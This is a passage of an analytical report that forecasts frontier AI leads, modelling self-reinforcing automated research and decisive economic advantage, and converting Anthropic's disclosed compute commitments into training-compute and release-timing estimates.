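By one estimate, the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points when it grows tenfold. For automated research to let a leader pull away, each ECI point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

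The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, and the product of the three terms is 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

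The average is probably below even 9 per cent, since people tend to overstate such gains and their labour is only one part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The researchers expect the effect of each point to keep growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029.

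The result also depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But a tenfold rate fits the other numbers poorly. With training compute growing fivefold a year, it implies that the frontier should rise by about 25 ECI points a year, compared with about 18 at the threefold rate. The observed rate is 14.

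*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1, though the shrinking gains can still add up. At 0.56, a secret method that makes a leader's research 10 per cent more productive eventually makes its algorithms about 24 per cent more efficient. With G = 15, that is worth about one month of lead.

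The reproduction number is hard to infer from the pace of progress. A company with a number below 1 can still advance quickly because it has excellent researchers or is buying many more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone can see progress accelerate. A sudden jump in one company's scores is therefore weak evidence that its research has become self-sustaining.

### What could stop the compounding

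Experiments need computing power, and AI researchers cannot replace all of them with reasoning. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If researchers have many more ideas to test but the same number of chips, more experiments will have to wait. How much this slows research depends on how well extra reasoning can replace extra experiments, and the one attempt to estimate that from companies' spending was inconclusive.

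Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the best-known case that software could accelerate anyway. Its researchers Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that automating AI research could plausibly make this progress three to six times as fast, with efficiency doubling every one to two months without any new chips. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they conclude that past discoveries alone don't make research accelerate. Acceleration requires AI systems to contribute a growing amount of research.

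Compute may limit the speed of progress even if AI research is automated. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In the first, the current trend stalls. In the second, humans keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI fully takes over its own improvement, at a pace that depends on the available compute. A company with more chips would then move faster than an equally capable rival.

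AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI learns to optimise only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55 per cent, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall figure only to about 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because AI cannot improve the remaining part. A leader could open a gap during such a spurt and lose it when rivals finish the same optimisations.

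The acceleration could also be limited to some fields. A company could pull far ahead in fields where software can check the results, such as optimising algorithms, while its models remained ordinary at work whose quality is harder to judge.

In a separate loop, more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips to train even more capable models. This already happens within individual companies, and it can favour the leader even if its AI never makes an independent discovery. It is slower than a loop in software alone because building data centres takes time. METR, in a note by two of the paper's nine authors, concludes that there is no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, so an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

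### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its rival stays on the usual trend, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Faster research speeds up only the algorithmic part of the leader's progress. If its research runs s times as fast as the rival's, the lead after t months is

lead = 3 + t × (s − 1) × ln 3 / ln 15

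The last fraction, about 0.41, is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. The table gives the result for three speeds. The last column shows the result if the rival's research speeds up by the same factor as soon as its model is as good as the leader's is today.

| Speed of leader's research | Leader's overall pace | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Gap if the rival also speeds up after 3 months |
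|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 5.4 months | 7.9 months | 4.2 ECI points |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 7.9 months | 12.7 months | 4.9 ECI points |
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 22.5 months | 41.9 months | 9.2 ECI points |

If the speed-up applied to all progress, including the growth of compute, the leads after one year would be 9, 15 and 51 months. The speed-up is unlikely to apply fully to compute, because automated researchers cannot accelerate the construction of chip factories and power stations by as much.

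The columns for one and two years assume that the rival never gets the speed-up, which is a strong assumption. If research doubles in speed once a developer has a model as good as the leader's present one, the rival will reach that point in three months and then follow the same path as the leader. The lead stays at three months however fast progress becomes, but the gap in capability grows because more progress happens in those three months. Three months of progress adds 3.5 ECI points at the present pace and 9.2 with research running five times as fast.

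The lead in months therefore grows only if the leader gets more research progress out of a given model than its rival later gets out of an equally good one. More compute to run agents and experiments would give the leader this advantage. Restricting the rival's access to chips would also help.

Copying, by contrast, shrinks the lead. Suppose it would halve any lead within a year if the leader made no extra progress. If the leader's research permanently runs 1.5 times as fast, its lead settles at about 3.5 months, barely more than at the start. The lead settles at about 7 months with a twofold speed-up and about 28 months with a fivefold one. The speed-up would have to keep increasing for the lead to grow without limit.

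### Gradual progress and decisive advantage

A lead can matter even if its length in months never grows. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Many people associated such an advantage with a sudden breakthrough by one project. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would probably be more gradual, because AI that is somewhat worse at speeding up research will exist before AI that is very good at it. Rivals would then have time to respond, and the world would be changing quickly before any one system could take over.

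Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that gradual progress could still give someone a decisive advantage. The last column of the table illustrates one way this could happen, in which two companies improve smoothly and stay three months apart while the difference between their models grows. Neither the ECI nor a lead measured in months shows how large the difference must be to decide a conflict or capture a market.

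Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when such a gap becomes irreversible. His model follows two economies, a leader and a follower, after AI has become able to replace human labour completely. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Leaving hardware aside, the first two change as follows:

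change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

If a is negative, ideas spread and the technology gap tends to close. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, and the gap is self-reinforcing. The constant c is always negative. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

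The gaps can widen even when a is negative, if β × ρ is greater than a × c. Suppose a and c are both −0.2, so a × c is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year. A leader can therefore pull away without recursive self-improvement, because wider use improves its AI, which in turn brings wider use. A hardware shortage can interrupt this process, but it can also protect the leader if the leader reinvests its higher income in chips faster than the follower can.

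Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The gap kept widening in almost four-fifths of the runs, and in about half of them the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap only from 46 to 62 per cent.

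These percentages are not probabilities, as Sytsma cautions. He drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, making the technology gap self-reinforcing. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The result depends mostly on whether a is positive, which is the point in dispute.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimate of faster software progress and Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after ideas have spread. If only a tenth stayed, the limit would be about 0.2. Nobody has measured this share, although the argument for a runaway lead depends on it, because the leader's gains would have to compound faster than they spread to competitors.

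Even when the technology gap is self-reinforcing, the hundredfold difference in income takes about ten years on average to appear. The model is therefore little help in predicting whether Anthropic or OpenAI will be ahead in 2028. It is more useful for judging when a follower can still respond. Sytsma simulated a strong package of measures, including tight restrictions on the leader's access to computing hardware, that begins once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

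## Converting spending plans into training compute

Companies announce computing power in dollars or gigawatts, often years before anyone switches it on. To estimate a lead from a compute ratio, a forecaster needs the number of FLOP that go into one model. Getting from one figure to the other takes six steps:

1. Separate firm commitments, which the company owes whether or not it uses the capacity, from options and deals it can cancel.
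2. Spread the money over the years in which it falls due.
3. Remove spending that does not buy compute.
4. Take the share left for research and training after serving customers.
5. Take the share that goes to a single training run.
6. Convert that amount to FLOP.

Anthropic is a useful example because it had to describe its main contracts before selling shares to the public. The public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October 2026, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November.

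### Which total to start from

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion because they count different contracts at different dates. The lowest total comes from a confidential draft of its IPO filing, which Reuters saw in September and which covered six suppliers (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up all the deals named in the public version from October and got $782–807 billion. TPUs, which appear in the table below, are Google's own AI chips.

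| Supplier | September draft, $ billion | October S-1, $ billion | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
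| Nscale | – | up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | – | 41.3 | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| SpaceX (xAI) | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | Starts in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract, but there is no fixed amount |
| Further TPU capacity | – | 125–150 | Deliveries 2028–2031 | Not stated |
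| **Total** | **518** | **782–807** | | |

The table accounts for the whole difference between the two totals. Larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google add $53 billion, the Nscale and Lambda deals add $86 billion, and the further TPU capacity adds $125–150 billion.

MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the figure as a fixed liability, since it includes potential spending as well as binding minimums. Anthropic had left its own total and the whole table of contractual obligations blank in October.

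*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, puts the planned spending at $542–567 billion. This includes $417 billion for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, plus the same $125–150 billion for later capacity. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date is doubtful because, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at that time, excluding equipment leases, and the company signed many of its largest deals in 2026.

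The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, quoted by thezvi, covers cloud agreements. It must exclude the Broadcom leases, because those leases and the deals the newspaper lists already total about $500 billion.

Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after the end of September, and that the Google commitment had risen to $121.3 billion. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). The named deals with stated amounts add up to about $644 billion. If the November total includes all of them, roughly $250 billion comes from contracts that the October filing did not describe.

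The $320.0 billion in the amendment's obligations table is part of the $895.4 billion. A further $150–175 billion has no fixed dollar commitment, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that Anthropic excludes it from both figures. Its size suggests that it is mostly the AMD deal and the further TPU capacity.

### What Anthropic must pay for

The Amazon contract shows how a firm commitment works. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than $110 billion by April 2036. If it used only $90 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $20 billion.

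Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts in the draft add up to $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total. In the October list, firm commitments come to about $482 billion, or 60 per cent. This figure consists of the contracts with the same four suppliers, Nscale's maximum and the $6.4 billion of the Lambda contract that does not depend on a site.

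The only available split for November comes from AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note that credits another firm, Cape Fear Advisors. According to the note, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier finding finance. The remaining 76 per cent would be firm commitments. The note is a weak source for such an important number, so the split needs checking against the amendment.

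The SpaceX contract is the largest that Anthropic can easily leave. In May it was worth $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion through May 2029, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Further agreements raised the maximum to $84.5 billion in the September draft and $120.5 billion in October. Anthropic expects full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December on. SpaceX can also cancel, and it competes with Anthropic through xAI's Grok models, so forecasters should not assume this capacity will still be available in 2028.

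A firm commitment binds the buyer to pay but doesn't guarantee that the supplier delivers on time. Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose contracted capacity if partners fail to raise the money for chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report. Anthropic will therefore spend at least the firm total if its suppliers deliver, and it can buy more at any time.

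### When the payments fall due

The Standard gives enough detail to divide the $895.4 billion into three periods.

| Period | Amount due, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 30 |

Dividing the total evenly over the period gives $47 billion a year, which is too low for every year until 2030 and too high afterwards. Dividing by contract length can also mislead. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, but Anthropic will pay much less than that in the first year because suppliers have yet to deliver much of the capacity.

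The disagreement over the headline total hardly affects forecasts of the next model. Between the two November amendments, the total rose by $5.5 billion, but the amount due in the first year rose by only $0.9 billion, to $70.7 billion. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a contract it signed in October 2026 will mostly affect models it trains in 2028.

Payments due in the coming year are also a better guide to available compute than announcement dates, because Anthropic pays for most capacity as it receives it. But they are not a forecast of its total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would total about $101 billion over the next four quarters.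 Contracts cover $70.7 billion of that, so Anthropic will either buy more compute at short notice or increase its spending more slowly than before.

### Removing what is not compute

Anthropic describes substantially all of its commitments as "related to compute and infrastructure", which covers more than chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, which the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. The Financial Times also reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which can power a training run but add no FLOP themselves, though Reuters could not verify the report.

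How much to remove depends on how the forecaster converts dollars into FLOP. The hourly price of renting a cloud chip includes the building, electricity and cooling. If the conversion uses that price, the forecaster should keep the cost of sites that are already running chips and remove only the cost of sites that are still empty. If it uses the purchase price of chips, the forecaster should remove all building and power costs.

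This matters more as Anthropic moves to what it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage the data centres and Anthropic itself leases the equipment. Chip leases typically last five years and site leases up to 20, so much of the $448 billion due after 2030 probably pays for buildings and power. Anthropic would need further contracts to fill those buildings with new chips.

The amount of compute a dollar buys also depends on the contract. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this compute cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals and that Anthropic plans to replace it as its own infrastructure comes online.

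Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium. If it was 50 per cent, the $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought under a long contract. Spending on compute rose by about 75 per cent from the second quarter to the third, but at that premium the amount of compute would have risen by only about 46 per cent, assuming Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter.

### What remains after serving customers

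Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27 per cent. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. Spending in this category grew almost fivefold from the first half of 2025, when it was about half of a much smaller total.

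The category also includes experiments, failed training runs and all the work Claude does for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them among these uses. As AI agents do more of the research, running them could take up a growing share of the 66 per cent without making any training run larger.

Serving customers may also take a larger share of compute in future. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so its serving costs in early 2026 were low partly because it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay. If the share for research and internal use fell from 66 to 50 per cent, the compute available for those purposes would fall by about a quarter. That error would be small compared with those in the next step.

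### From the research budget to one run

The final runs that produced finished models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Developers try many designs at small scale before committing to an expensive run, and some large runs never lead to a product.

The steps so far imply that Anthropic's largest final training run in the year to September 2027 would cost $2.1 billion, or 3 per cent of the $70.7 billion in payments due that year. If 10 per cent of the payments does not buy usable compute, $63.6 billion remains, of which 66 per cent, or $42 billion, goes to research, training and internal use. If a tenth of that goes to final runs, they cost $4.2 billion together. Anthropic trains several models a year, and if the largest takes half the money for final runs, its run costs $2.1 billion.

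The one-tenth share is the least reliable number in this calculation. It comes from one company in one year, and the share can change greatly from year to year. A company that has just finished designing a new model may use much of its fleet to train it, then run experiments the following year. A range of 2 to 20 per cent for the largest run alone seems reasonable until a company publishes better data.

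### What one gigawatt can train

When a company announces gigawatts instead of dollars, the calculation starts from the number of chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds × share of the site

Two announcements give a rough idea of how many chips a gigawatt can run. Aesop Academy puts the Colossus 1 data centre, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic, at roughly 300 megawatts and an estimated 220,000 chips. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run about 730,000 chips. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reported a deal for up to a million TPUs and "well over one gigawatt", which implies fewer than a million TPUs per gigawatt.

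Peak speed depends on the chip and on the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training, and newer chips can be more than twice as fast. Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds at lower precision, so a forecaster has to use the same precision throughout.

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The length of the training run and the share of the site's chips it uses are business decisions, since the same chips may also be needed to serve customers or run experiments.

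The table gives three sets of assumptions for a one-gigawatt site.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700,000 | 750,000 | 800,000 |
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 1 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |
| Share of the site | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 9.3 × 10^27 |

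In the middle case, 750,000 chips have a combined peak of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second and achieve about 3.9 × 10^20. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the whole site could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, and 70 per cent of it could perform 2.1 × 10^27.

The high result is about 20 times the low one, although no input varies by more than a factor of 2.5. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range above is a 90 per cent interval (counting chips and peak speed as one input) and the errors are independent, the combined interval runs from about 1 × 10^27 to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

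With the middle inputs, a one-gigawatt site would provide four times the largest published estimate of training compute, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the low inputs, it would fall slightly short of that estimate, so a model trained at a one-gigawatt site would not necessarily set a record for training compute. Matching the 4 × 10^27 FLOP that the fivefold trend implies for November 2026 would take two gigawatts with the middle inputs.

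### From dollars to FLOP

The deals themselves don't give a usable rate for converting dollars into gigawatts, because the rates they imply differ too widely. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists Amazon's capacity as up to 5 gigawatts over ten years, so the $110 billion minimum works out to $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year. Dividing the original SpaceX contract's $15 billion a year by the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 gives $50 billion per gigawatt per year.

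The Amazon figure for spending per unit of capacity is too low because it divides the least Anthropic can spend by the most capacity it might receive. The SpaceX figure is too high because, as Cape Fear Advisors note, the contract covered two data-centre clusters, while 300 megawatts is the capacity of only one.

A price per chip-hour is a safer basis for the conversion. Suppose an hour on a chip as fast as an H100 costs $2.50. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chip performs 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour, so a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Halving the assumed price would double the FLOP per dollar. At $2.50 an hour, the $2.1 billion run uses about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the training compute of Grok 4. The next table shows the effect of varying each step.

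| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Share that buys usable compute | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share for research, training and internal use | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| Share of that for the largest run | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of the largest run | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Price per chip-hour | $4.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
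| Training compute, FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.5 × 10^27 |

The range is wider than for the gigawatt, mainly because the share for the largest run is uncertain by a factor of ten. Better information about the contracts would narrow the range very little. Still, the steps avoid a much larger error. Treating the whole $900.9 billion as one model's budget would give 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP at the same price, more than 400 times the middle estimate.

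We can check these results by calculating how many chips they imply. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $2.1 billion pays for about 390,000 chips for 90 days. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, they would need just over half a gigawatt, which is plausible for a company with several multi-gigawatt contracts.

The high case would need about 3.1 million such chips, drawing more than four gigawatts, for the same 90 days. That is most of the capacity Amazon may provide over a decade, so Anthropic probably can't reach the high case before late 2027. A limit near 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the top of the combined range for a one-gigawatt site, is more plausible, though Anthropic could exceed it by training across several sites or for much longer.

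### Why a larger budget can go with a smaller run

OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, which would be about 1.6-fold over the roughly five months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the spending on the two models was also about five months apart, the share of compute spending that went into the flagship model's training run must have fallen by at least 38 per cent.

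For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Developing post-training methods can take many experiments, which count toward the budget but not toward the finished model's training compute. A smaller model also needs less compute to run, which helps a company that has too few chips to serve its customers.

A company's chips are also less interchangeable than its dollars. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, and it doesn't disclose how much of each it has. A large training run normally uses one type of chip at one site or a few closely connected sites. Two companies with equal budgets could therefore have quite different limits on their largest run if one has a single big site and the other rents capacity from eight suppliers.

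The timing of a training run has a similar effect. If a company's compute grows fourfold over a year, the last quarter provides 39 per cent of that year's total and the first only 14 per cent. A 90-day run on a tenth of the company's computing capacity would therefore use almost three times as much compute at the end of the year as at the beginning, on the same annual budget.

The ratio of two companies' budgets is therefore a poor substitute for the compute ratio in the months formula. Suppose one company spends $80 billion on compute and puts 2 per cent of it into its largest training run, while its rival spends $40 billion and puts in 6 per cent. If both pay the same price for compute, the rival uses 1.5 times as much to train its model, with half the budget.

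## What determines when a planned model can be released

Before a developer can release a model, it has to raise money, order chips, secure a site with enough power, pretrain the model, post-train it and test it. It often also gives selected customers early access. Forecasters can work backwards from a release date to find when each stage must begin. The table does this for a model planned for general sale on 1 June 2028.

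| Stage | How long it has taken | In the example | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for selected customers | About four weeks or more for Google's Gemini 4 Argon | May 2028 | Further testing |
| Post-training and testing | Seven months for GPT-4, often less since then | January to April 2028 | Use by the company's own staff |
| Pretraining | Weeks or months | October to December 2027 | Post-training trials on smaller models |
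| Chips, site and power | 12 to 18 months from order to use | Order between April and October 2026 | Experiments on older chips |
| Raising money | About five months for Anthropic's share sale | Early 2026, or later if suppliers lend | Almost everything, if payment is due on delivery |

The five months run from June, when Anthropic confidentially filed a draft S-1 (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026), to 19 November, when its shares began trading.

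A delay in one stage doesn't always delay the release, because the developer can train a smaller model instead. If the chips for a three-month run arrive a month late, the developer can release the model a month late, or keep the release date and train for only two months. The shorter run uses a third less compute, which at G = 15 is equivalent to losing 1.8 months of progress. Waiting loses only one month, so it is the better choice unless a rival is about to release something or customers are threatening to leave.

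### Whether the money will be there

Until mid-2026, Anthropic had plenty of cash but too few chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and most of the capacity it could have bought would have arrived a year or more later.

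Payments will be much larger from now on. The table compares them with Anthropic's revenue and the money it can draw on.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026, annualised | 46 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026, annualised | 68 |
| Contracted payments, year to September 2027 (as of 2 November) | 70 |
| Contracted payments per year, October 2027 to December 2030 | 116 |
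| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | 132 |
| Anthropic's proceeds from the public share sale in November | 79 |
| Shares sold privately to chip and cloud companies | 26 |
| Bank credit line | 15 |
| Further convertible notes available from Amazon, Broadcom and Google | up to 77 |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives the proceeds of the public sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports the private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the amounts for the credit line and the convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It also reports that Amazon's and Google's further investments are conditional.

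Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $68 billion by the third quarter, which is close to the payments due over the following twelve months. Those payments will be harder to cover from October 2027, when they rise to an average of $116 billion a year. Tom's Hardware compared revenue of $46 billion a year with the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost once suppliers have delivered everything, but those two figures are for different years.

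Anthropic's cash in September and the proceeds from its two share sales add up to $237 billion. If revenue covered only the company's other costs, that money would pay for all its contracted compute until early 2029. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to delay a model planned for 2027, although it could affect compute orders for later models.

Anthropic needs more revenue to pay the later bills without using its savings. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of every dollar it earned in the first half of 2026. At that rate, revenue of about $143 billion a year would cover those expenses and $116 billion of compute, but leave nothing for salaries. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter. At that pace, it would reach $143 billion a year in about six months. It would take a year at 20 per cent a quarter, and almost two years at 10 per cent.

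Anthropic's revenue growth is hard to predict because its customers can leave their contracts more easily than Anthropic can leave its compute commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Many contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Understanding AI, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments.

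Long lead times make this risk worse. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year and that orders 12 to 18 months ahead has to plan for four to eight times the compute it uses today. Dario Amodei said in early 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it expected tenfold growth and got fivefold. For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue might order enough capacity for $100 billion. If revenue reached only $50 billion, it would have to pay for twice the capacity it needed.

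Investors' willingness to pay can also change within weeks. In early November, some were urging Anthropic to accept a lower valuation, partly because technology shares had been falling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. But Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, up from a planned 825 million at $70 to $78. The planned sale would have raised about $58 billion at the lowest price, instead of $81 billion. The $23 billion difference equals about four months of contracted payments in the coming year.

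OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. It can still borrow or sell shares privately, but the delay could matter because in 2028 it would train on chips ordered in the first half of 2027. If its compute grew threefold a year and it placed its orders six months late, it would have 58 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had on a given date. At G = 15, that would set its progress back by about 2.4 months.

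### How suppliers' loans shift the risk

Anthropic can get chips without raising all the money itself. Hindustan Times describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, the chipmaker, guarantees much of the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

These deals let a developer get chips before it could afford to buy them. The developer's rent repays the lenders over several years. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover the debt it guaranteed, and the lenders would bear losses on the rest. Anthropic still bears the risk that demand will be lower than expected, because it can leave its Broadcom leases only after a default.

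Borrowing directly would be fairly expensive for Anthropic. thezvi gives its bonds a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade, and says its junior debt, which is repaid after other loans, yields around 8.5 per cent. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $850 million a year in interest on each $10 billion it borrowed. A supplier with a better credit rating can borrow for less, which is one reason to have it guarantee the loans.

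Anthropic could lose several sources of funding at once because some of its suppliers also finance it. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Broadcom has bought shares in Anthropic, guaranteed debt for its chips and offered to lend it money. If AI companies lost value, these suppliers would have less money for new sites just when Anthropic found it harder to sell shares. Buying from eight suppliers gives Anthropic little protection against this.

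If Anthropic ran short of money, it would probably cut its short-term compute first, since that costs more and involves no long commitment. It would then end the SpaceX contract, which it can leave at short notice from early 2027, and contracts whose conditions suppliers have not yet met. It would save nothing by leaving unused the capacity it has firmly committed to pay for.

Such cuts could hurt training more than customers. In the third quarter, short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending, or about 40 per cent of its capacity if it cost 50 per cent more than long-term compute. Suppose Anthropic gave up all its short-term compute but kept the same amount for customers and free access. If it divided its capacity as it did in the first half of the year, those uses took 34 of every 100 units. The amount left for research and training would then fall from 66 units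 to 26, or by about 60 per cent. The next model would probably be smaller or later, even though Anthropic had kept every long-term contract.

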